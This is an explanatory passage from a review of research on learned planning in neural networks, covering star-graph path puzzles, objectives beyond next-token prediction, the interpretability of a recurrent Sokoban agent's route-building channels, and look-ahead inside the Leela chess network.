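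Models trained on 200,000 puzzles of one shape and tested on new puzzles of the same shape were about 49% accurate with two branches, 20% with five and 8% to 10% with ten. This is roughly $1/d$ for $d$ branches, the same as picking a branch at random. Both Transformers, the standard design for language models, and Mamba, a recurrent design, failed in this way.

Further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random branch, models trained on up to ten branches followed that branch to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the models learned to write the path backward from the goal, they solved at least 96% of the same puzzles, so they were capable of the necessary lookups. Training a model on the first choice alone didn't help, and accuracy remained at 50% for two branches and 19% for five. The later nodes could have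 taught the model each step of the way back, but they don't when it can predict them by copying. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, because transformers can learn the backward solution when the objective changes.

A model that works back from the goal is not really planning under the three-part test, because only one path leads back and there are no options to compare. The puzzle tests whether a distant outcome can determine an early choice, which is narrower than planning but necessary for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation, and language models trained to predict the next token do sometimes prepare words in advance.

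### Objectives that repair the failure

The most direct fix is to hide the true earlier tokens. In what Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, the model sees blanks in place of the answer so far and has to produce the whole path from the puzzle alone. With this training, GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model that had already trained on ordinary text, solved nearly all puzzles with up to ten branches of five nodes (counting the start). Its accuracy rose first on the later nodes, which is consistent with learning to work backward. But it solved none with 20 branches, and models without earlier training failed on almost everything. Most of those models could not even fit the training puzzles without the shortcut.

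Other methods keep the true tokens and have the model predict more than one token ahead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that predicting a single extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two branches of five nodes. They explain the gain with a two-layer network and paths of three nodes. In this setup, the token after next is the goal, which already appears in the prompt. Predicting it trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer then only has to look up the node before it. Next-token training gives the first layer no such separate signal, so both layers have to become useful at the same time.

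Predicting several tokens at once doesn't always work, however. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at once failed on star graphs with five branches of five nodes, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict its own next internal state succeeded on every star graph tested, including those with seven branches of seven nodes.

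Another approach changes the training text instead of the objective. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a later part of the path and inserted it before the first choice, between special markers. In the small graph, the model might train on "5, [8], 4, 8, 1". The trained model reached perfect accuracy with as many as 20 branches of five nodes, even when it wrote its answer without an inserted goal. With two branches of ten nodes, it still guessed unless it wrote a subgoal first, which raised its accuracy to 91%.

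In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trained the model to fill them in from the rest. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. With next-token training on both the original and reversed sequences, accuracy was 49%, so adding backward examples isn't enough.

| Change to training | Branches × nodes | Next-token accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
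|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tokens hidden (Bachmann and Nagarajan) | 5 × 5 | 19% | 99% |
| Earlier tokens hidden (Bachmann and Nagarajan) | 2 × 20 | 49% | 0% |
| One extra token predicted (Huang and colleagues) | 2 × 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Future goals inserted (Thankaraj and colleagues) | 20 × 5 | 5% | 100% |
| Future goals inserted, model writes its own (Thankaraj and colleagues) | 2 × 10 | 50% | 91% |

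The gains are usually smaller on ordinary tasks. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) added temporary tokens during training, each of which had to predict a token several steps ahead. Their method solved a variety of star graphs, but on a set of school maths problems it raised a small model's accuracy only from 38.9% to 42.1%.

Predicting several tokens may help in ways other than removing the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node, where copying never works. Next-token models began to learn on these trees and improved with more data, but models that predicted several tokens still did better in most settings. The difference was largest on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the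 model predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%. 3-SAT is closer to real planning than a star graph because each early choice restricts many later ones, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the network compares alternatives.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Next-token training on worked solutions teaches a model to imitate them. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers itself and receives rewards based on the results, so its own early choices affect its reward. For example, if it starts the star graph with "5, 7", copying takes it to 9 and it gets no reward.

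*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on finding paths through a fixed graph of 100 nodes. The prompt gave only a start and a target, so a small one-layer transformer had to learn the graph from example routes. The researchers trained it on ten random routes for each of about a fifth of the connected pairs and tested it on the rest.

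If a model learns to find routes through a graph by imitating examples, and its prediction of the next node depends only on the current node and the target, ideal imitation provably reproduces the frequencies in the examples. For instance, if example routes to node T went from node A to B three times and to C once, the model will choose B 75% of the time when it is at A and the target is T. If no example route to T passed through A, training does not constrain the model's choice there, even if the examples contain every piece of a valid route. Imitation therefore does not train the model to join the pieces together.

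Reinforcement learning helps models plan by letting them explore. Wang and colleagues studied policy gradient, the method behind most reinforcement learning of language models. They proved that if valid routes receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, its loss is the same as the loss for imitating the valid routes that the model has just produced. The advantage over imitating the original examples is that the model finds valid routes missing from them and then trains on those routes. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, models trained by reinforcement learning captured the possible moves better than models trained by imitation, which often missed the rarer ones.

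This equivalence suggests that reinforcement learning alone would not fix the model's failure on the star graph. Each puzzle has only one correct path, so the model's successes contain nothing that the worked solutions lacked. Rewards would concentrate training on the first choice, but Bachmann and Nagarajan's models couldn't learn that choice in isolation either. Reinforcement learning is more likely to work if the model can write intermediate steps, because it might happen to write the path backward before answering, and rewards would then reinforce doing so.

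Reinforcement learning also has drawbacks. Under policy gradient, the model's routes kept becoming less varied even after it had solved every training problem. Each route the model happens to take becomes more likely, so chance differences can build up until it rarely uses the alternatives. A penalty for drifting from the original model preserved variety but could reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains the model to estimate the value of each possible next step. Rewarding only complete valid routes biased these estimates. Rewarding arrival at the target and penalising each impossible move fixed the problem, and the model's routes then stayed varied.

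But a model can get better at finding routes without planning. The attention patterns in these small transformers indicated that the next step depended mainly on the current node and the target, so a lookup table of which neighbours lead toward which targets would be enough to choose it. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can fill in more of this stored knowledge, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates a planner.

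Planning does not require reinforcement learning either. The Sokoban agents learned to plan from rewards, but the navigation networks of Jensen and colleagues learned by imitating optimal actions. Copying was of little use in their hardest task, because the network had to choose its actions after the reward schedule had disappeared. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate people could also teach it to plan, because predicting someone who plans may require some of the same mechanisms. How much planning the model needs depends on the text, since a model that can predict most of a person's solution from its earlier steps has little need to work out how the person chose the first step.

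## How a recurrent network builds a plan by repeated computation

Researchers have studied learned planning in unusual detail in a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Each level has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor. As in the small corridor puzzle, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so an agent that acts first and learns from the result may learn too late. An agent with an internal model can try the push there first without affecting the real level. Remembering past levels doesn't help much, because a program generates the levels at random and the test levels are new.

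### Three layers, three passes

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, researchers at DeepMind tested whether a network could learn to plan without any special structure for planning. They built it from a standard component, the convolutional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory and what to overwrite. The convolutional version arranges this memory as a grid. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the level, and it updates each square's numbers from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a channel, which is a map of the level with one number on each square.

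The main version has three of these layers, and all three run three times before each move. If $s_{t-1}$ is the memory left from the previous move, $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the level and $f$ is one pass through the three layers, the new memory is

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

The network applies the same function with the same weights in every pass, so it can do more computation without needing more weights. It runs nine layers of new computation before each move, and because its memory persists between moves, the tenth move can draw on ninety layers. A final block then turns the grid into a probability for each of the four directions and a value estimate.

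The agent trained by playing levels, and a model-free algorithm made its moves more likely when they led to a higher return than the value estimate had predicted. The network had no solved levels to imitate.

By making repeated passes, the network can apply a small operation as many times as a level requires. If one pass can lengthen a route by a square or two, several passes can build a long route. The network can store the route on the grid as an arrow on each square the route crosses. A long route then needs no more memory per square than a short one, and each layer can extend it using only information from neighboring squares.

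The table gives the share of new levels that several designs solved in tests by Guez and colleagues.

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC (the network above) | Recurrent, grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Convolutional, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Consults a learned model of the environment | 21% | 84% |
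| LSTM | Recurrent, memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers arranged like a classic planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The three designs with built-in planning mechanisms all did worse than the general-purpose DRC. Recurrence alone wasn't enough, because the LSTM without a grid did worse than two networks with no memory.

Repeating the same layers within each move does not seem essential. Guez and colleagues stacked nine different layers and ran them once per move, while still keeping the network's memory from one move to the next. This network learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the one that repeated its layers, and did slightly better on harder levels (94% against 91.5%). A single layer repeated nine times was less effective.

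The ResNet is the most useful comparison because it plays well without recurrence. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained both designs again and compared them on medium-difficulty levels, defined as those that a smaller network failed ten times when its memory was wiped before every move. The recurrent network solved 77% of these levels and the ResNet 59%, although the ResNet had more than twice as many weights.

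Probes could also read future box movements from the ResNet's activations, even 50 moves ahead, so a network can hold a long plan without recurrence. But the ResNet has to compute its plan from scratch before every move, while the recurrent network can continue from its earlier computation. The ResNet's plan did not improve as the agent took more steps.

### More time before the first move

Researchers test whether the network plays better with extra time by showing it the opening picture of a level several times and ignoring the moves it chooses. Each repeat, or thinking step, gives the network three more passes. This is a form of test-time compute, since the weights don't change.

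Guez and colleagues found that up to ten thinking steps raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, and that an LSTM without a grid did not benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that six thinking steps raised success by 4.7%, but that success fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In a collection of levels made for human players, the agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level, but solved another with up to 16 and failed it with 32.

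Extra thinking steps give only a modest overall gain, partly because the network can keep planning while the agent walks. Much of the gain comes from levels where an early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. On the levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. In one such level, the agent without extra steps first moved a third box aside, then blocked the second box's route while pushing the first. With the extra steps, it pushed the first box straight to its target and left the route open.

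Extra time also helped more on levels with longer solutions. However, the number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The network therefore probably doesn't use this time to imitate A*.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of extra thinking steps by comparing eight with none at many points during a training run of 2 billion steps. Most of the benefit had appeared by training step 70 million. On hard levels, it grew a little more until about 200 million and then held steady. On medium-difficulty levels, it slowly shrank, even though the network kept getting better at them. They speculate that the network had learned when to take more time on its own, so forcing it to wait helped less.

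### Walking in circles

The agent has no action for standing still, but it can walk in a loop and return to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and they argue that training favoured it because it gives the network more passes before a push that the agent can't undo. In the version they trained, each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and finishing a level adds 10, so a short loop is worthwhile if it prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable.

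Several results support this. The agent made 13,702 loops on the medium-difficulty levels, mostly starting within the first five moves. Giving the agent six thinking steps before its first move eliminated about 75% of these early loops. The researchers also stopped the agent when it was about to start a loop and kept it in place for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves it would have made after the loop, and continued to do so for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution.

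The agent also paces when its plan is poor. A probe's reading of the plan was 51% accurate at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. The plan improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at other times.

The best evidence that the loops give the agent time to compute comes from changing the training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could stand still, and penalized standing still less than moving, by varying amounts. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agents did it instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. If the loops were only navigation errors, reducing this penalty should not have led the agents to replace them with standing still. Some loops remained, so a small share may well be accidental. The agent also walks in loops after it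 has made a level unsolvable, when extra computation can't help.

A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop did poorly, which suggests that the network has no explicit record of looping. Perhaps the agent wanders because no route is strong enough yet to send it toward a box.

### Reading the plan square by square

Better play with more time isn't conclusive evidence of planning, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network would store it square by square, and defined two concepts:

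- **agent approach direction**: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never"
- **box push direction**: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never"

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each level ended. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. With 160 adjustable weights, it was far too small to solve a puzzle by itself.

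The table shows average F1 scores for the second layer. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the true arrows and predicts few false ones. The averages weight "never" and the four directions equally, because otherwise a probe could score well by always predicting "never".

| Concept | From the network's memory, one square | From the raw level, one square | From the raw level, 3 × 3 squares |
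|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The probes scored barely better when they were also given the network's memory for the neighbouring squares, so the network seems to store each square's arrow at that square.

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the map and found that the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. When two routes led to the same target, the network sometimes redirected one box to a different target. Over five thinking steps (15 extra passes), the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely.

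Hand-built levels tested whether the extra time goes into extending routes. Each level has a dead-end corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target lies on the corridor's entrance square, with a second box next to it. Pushing the second box onto the second target earns an immediate reward but blocks the agent from entering the corridor. The agent should instead push that box out of the way so that it can still reach the box and target at the far end.

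The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long, respectively. We would expect this if the network builds a route back from the far end of the corridor at a steady speed, and the route changes the first move only once it reaches the entrance. The decoded plans developed this way in several examples. If the extra steps instead improved the network's analysis of the position in general, longer corridors would not obviously need more of them.

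The network also formed plans in situations it never met in training. When the researchers removed the agent from the image, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the routes later faded. When a wall appeared across a planned route partway through a level, the network planned a way around it. But when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

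### Rewriting the plan

To check that the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them in levels they built with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe learns one vector for each direction and one for "never", and adding a vector to a square's memory pushes the network toward representing that direction, or "never", at that square. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They did not mark the rest of the long route, so the network had to compute it.

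Applying this intervention to the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The decoded plans also changed to the long route, so the agent wasn't taking it by accident.

These levels were simple, and the effect is weaker on ordinary hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares at thousands of positions in hard levels. Changing a box arrow produced the intended move 49% of the time, while changing an agent arrow did so only 7% of the time. When they counted a position as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figures rose to 82% and 21%. The box edits seemed to work only when the new push would not obviously trap the box. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan.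 The box routes appear to be the core of the plan, and the agent's path mostly follows from them.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with clearly readable arrows also solved more levels when given thinking time. This fits the idea that the extra passes improve the arrows. But many abilities improve together early in training, so the interventions are stronger evidence.

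### How a route grows

Probes and interventions show that the network has a plan and uses it, but not how it computes the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights in *Interpreting learned search*. They inspected all 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) and could label 75. Of these, 59 are path channels, most of which represent movement in one direction. For example, a "box right" channel is strongly active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

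Here is a simplified example with a box (B), a target (T) and two equally good routes. An arrow marks a square where the channel for that direction is active.

```
 start        both routes     selection

B . . .        B > > v         B . . .
. . . .        v . . v         v . . .
. . . T        > > > T         > > > T
```

The network starts a route at both ends. The weights that process the picture activate path channels near boxes and targets, and the arrows these channels represent lead away from the box and toward the target.

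The network extends routes using kernels, small blocks of weights that connect the channels across neighbouring squares. One kind continues a route in a straight line, so if "right" is active on one square, it becomes active on the next square to the right. Matching kernels extend routes backward from targets. Other kernels make turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

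Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as the network's internal model. The kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square right and can move again from there.

The kernels alone would extend a route through walls and past targets. The route stops at walls and targets because signals from the picture, and from channels that mark fixed features of the level, subtract activation there.

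The network can prune a route that reaches a dead end. Activation there can become negative, and the kernels that extend routes then spread the negative values back along the route and weaken it. In one large level, a route growing back from the target reached a junction, continued straight, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative activation spread back to the junction, and the other branch grew instead and met the route coming from the box.

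When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. Repeating this change at similar points in 512 levels prevented the pruning in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% of cases in the channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other uses.

**Selecting.** On each square, the channels for imminent moves in different directions suppress each other, so a slight advantage grows until only one direction is left. In the example, "down" wins the tie because its weights happen to be slightly stronger than those for "right". When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active.

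The network then turns the box's route into a move. It copies the route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. It also extends a path from the agent to the box. A few channels pick out the direction on the agent's square and pass it to the final block. After the move, the new picture erases the arrow the agent just followed.

The network uses separate channels for roughly the next 10 moves and for moves 10 to 50 steps away, because a single set of arrows would fail when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. While the first box still has to cross, its arrow keeps the second box's arrow out of the short-term channels. Once the first box has passed, the second arrow moves from the long-term channels to the short-term ones. Together, the channels predict movements up to about 50 moves ahead. Given one square where a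 certain movement will happen and one where it won't, they rank the first higher more than 95% of the time.

### Removing the plan

To measure how much the agent depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the channels' contents with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting from an empty memory. This keeps the short-term computation but deletes what the channels had built up over earlier moves. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because path channels outnumber the others, they also tried this on random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the plan therefore accumulates in the path channels, but the other channels also store something useful.

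The account also explains why the network fails on large levels. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger levels by replacing its final block with a small probe. It could then solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, but nothing larger, no matter how long it ran. Activation fades as a route gets longer, and the small training levels never required very long routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This successful repair justifies more confidence in the account than a fit to past observations alone would. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 was too much for one very large level, where the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

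### How much of this is search

A classical search program needs a way to represent positions, a model of how actions change them, a rule for which options to explore and a way to score the results. The network has something like each of these. It also searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which suits Sokoban because both are obvious places to start.

A classical program usually represents the whole board at each step of a plan, while this network mostly plans for each box separately. This saves a lot of computation but can cause mistakes. In one simple level, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. The network also extends all its routes at the same time, whereas a standard search extends one position at a time.

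In this network, the strength of a route's activation both represents the route and determines whether it survives. A chess program, by contrast, gives each line of play a separate value and compares the values. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate value for each plan in the network and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. The later account suggests that the network doesn't need a separate value to choose between plans.

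The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects first; its scoring does not measure length directly. To separate the effect of length from that of connection time, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a head start on two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, leaving two squares to complete on each. The network chose the longer route, because it arrived with stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

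Some of the network's behavior remains unexplained. Nobody has worked out how it determines when to leave one box and move another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Small and apparently irrelevant changes to an obstacle can change its route. Routes also tend to grow toward boxes and targets up to about 10 or 15 squares away, and the researchers don't know why. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels.

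A more important gap is that the kernels, while they explain well why a route doesn't go through a wall, explain less well how the network rejects a route that is open to the box but gives the agent nowhere to stand and push, as in the corridor example at the start. Bush and colleagues saw the network abandon routes like this, so it must have some source of information about whether the agent can get into position to push.

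The detailed account also covers only one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues expect other networks of the same design to learn the same procedure in Sokoban, but they don't necessarily expect this for other designs or other games. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a ResNet and in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they did not trace the weights.

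### Is it a learned optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that one can identify a planning process inside the network and a learned measure of value that differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, whereas the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length.

The claim that the network searches is convincing, because it forms competing routes, discards those that run into walls and acts on the one that remains. The evidence for an internal objective is weaker. The network behaves as if its objective were to connect every box to a target, even in levels with no agent. But no part of the network represents that objective separately from the kernels that draw the routes, so a sceptic could fairly call the process a very good heuristic for drawing and repairing lines on a grid.

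The name still seems justified, though in a narrow sense, because a learned optimiser doesn't have to store its objective in one place. Someone can give a chess program a different goal by changing its scoring function, but giving this network a different goal would probably require changing the same weights that encode how boxes move.

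## Look-ahead in a network with a fixed number of layers

The Sokoban network can extend a route by running the same layers again for as long as the agent waits. A standard transformer can't do this because it has a fixed number of layers and runs each one once before it gives an answer. Easy and hard positions therefore get the same amount of computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single pass can't run a search of unbounded length or decide when to stop. A single pass could still look a few moves ahead if successive layers worked out successive parts of a line of play.

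Chess is a good test of look-ahead. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a separate tree search, written by its designers, that tries out continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and studies only the network that proposes moves. This network receives only the current position, so any look-ahead must happen in its activations. A slightly smaller version, also playing without search, earned a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

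### One position per square

The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 components called attention heads, which copy information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much one receives from the other. At the end, the network scores a move using only the numbers at the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about a future move on the squares where that move starts and lands.

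In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn must capture it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of that rook move. Counting both players' moves, g6 is the target square of the first and second moves, and h4 is the target of the third.

The researchers wanted puzzles that, like this one, are hard to solve by general principles. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a much weaker network gave more than a 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore show what the network can do in sharp tactical positions, but reveal little about how it chooses an ordinary move.

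### Swapping activations between two boards

For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted copy by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that made the winning move a bad one according to Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the winning move became much less likely, the original activations at that square had held information the network needed to choose it.

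They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. The square with the altered piece mattered most in early layers, the target of the third move stood out in middle layers, and the target of the first move mattered most in late layers. Swapping the third move's target in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Swapping the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

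Information about h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the knight move. One head in layer 12 often carries it there. The researchers zeroed the single weight in this head that lets the first move's target receive information from the third move's target. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

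Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In the example, they would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 but leave the link to the rook's current square intact. Across puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads that matched the third move's piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

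Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations. Given the first move's target square, the probe predicts the third move's target square and then the square that piece starts from. Using the activations after layer 12, it predicted the third move's target with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only because Leela solves all these puzzles and the opponent's replies are mostly forced.

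Sacrifices account for much of the effect. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, as on g6, compared with 47% in the original collection. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and the single weight in the layer-12 head mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

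*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Swapping activations at the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy but still did better than one trained on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

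Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle, so their work did not show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz therefore collected 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. One would expect this if later moves in both lines affect the choice.

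Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found further signs of this in a newer Leela network. They split its activations into features, many of which match recognisable facts such as "an enemy rook defends along this row". For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only about 7% of the features on the two lists combined appeared on both. The network seems to score candidate moves largely in parallel and combine the scores at the end. This process compares options, but the network could score them without predicting what happens next.

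### Solutions that disappear before the output

Lin and colleagues also examined a position with a checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move 28.8% and a quieter pawn capture 35.8%. Removing one of White's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network had put too much weight on defence.

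In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that this kind of failure is common in the network Jenner and colleagues had studied. They determined the network's preferred move after every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the output stage. When these truncated networks played chess, their ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1,670 with all but the last, and the full network reached 2,268.

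In many puzzles, a middle or late layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 of them and 23,601 solved puzzles, using selection rules like those of the earlier study. They kept only cases in which Leela played the rest of the winning line correctly once it was given the first move. Nearly half ended in checkmate.

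In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, and only the final computation on each square displaced it. This makes it less likely that a middle layer found the move by luck, for instance because early layers favor captures and many of the solutions are captures.

Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles:

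- The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect.
- Zeroing the same single weight in layer 12 again lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one example, the move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- Probes found the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

Most effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but the network was clearly looking ahead, and its look-ahead still supported the move it later rejected.

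In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and about three quarters of the winning first moves give check. The network usually plays a quiet move instead. To see when this preference arises, the researchers scored each layer's favoured moves for properties such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

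They then changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. They had worked out the direction of the change from ordinary play, not puzzles. With the change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, so the change must do more than uncover solutions that were already there. It probably makes the network favor bolder moves in general, which helps in puzzles. Together with the look-ahead tests, this is good evidence that learned caution is a major cause of the forgetting, though nobody has traced how the late layers implement it.

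The caution probably arises because safe moves are usually right in normal games, and the preference for them carries over to positions where they are wrong. The training target doesn't seem to be the cause. Leela's network learns to match the moves that a tree search examines most, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. Training would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up. The last layer's adjustments help on puzzles that the network solves.

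A network can therefore compute a good plan and not act on it. It can form a plan and represent some of its consequences, but fail the third condition of the three-part test because something else decides the action. An observer who saw only Leela's look-ahead circuit would predict the wrong move. Language models navigating a small grid showed a similar gap between planning and acting. Sandmann and colleagues add that such hidden abilities might surface when a system receives unusual or adversarial inputs.

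### Look-ahead or pattern matching?

Leela might not be planning, even if all these measurements are correct. Chess players know many standard combinations by sight, and a network could store thousands of them. A detector for "knight sacrifice on g6, then rook mates on h4" would put important information on h4, send it to g6 and let a probe read the rook move. Some of Cruz's results fit this explanation well. The layer-12 head responds to certain patterns of target squares and is most active when checkmate is near. It also carries information back along lines that Leela doesn't choose. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

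Strong play alone doesn't show that a network looks ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the chess engine Stockfish. For each legal move, the network learned to predict the chance of winning that Stockfish had estimated after searching for 50 milliseconds. Without running a search, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. But a network could choose the same moves without looking ahead if it had learned general patterns that let it estimate the chance of winning very accurately.

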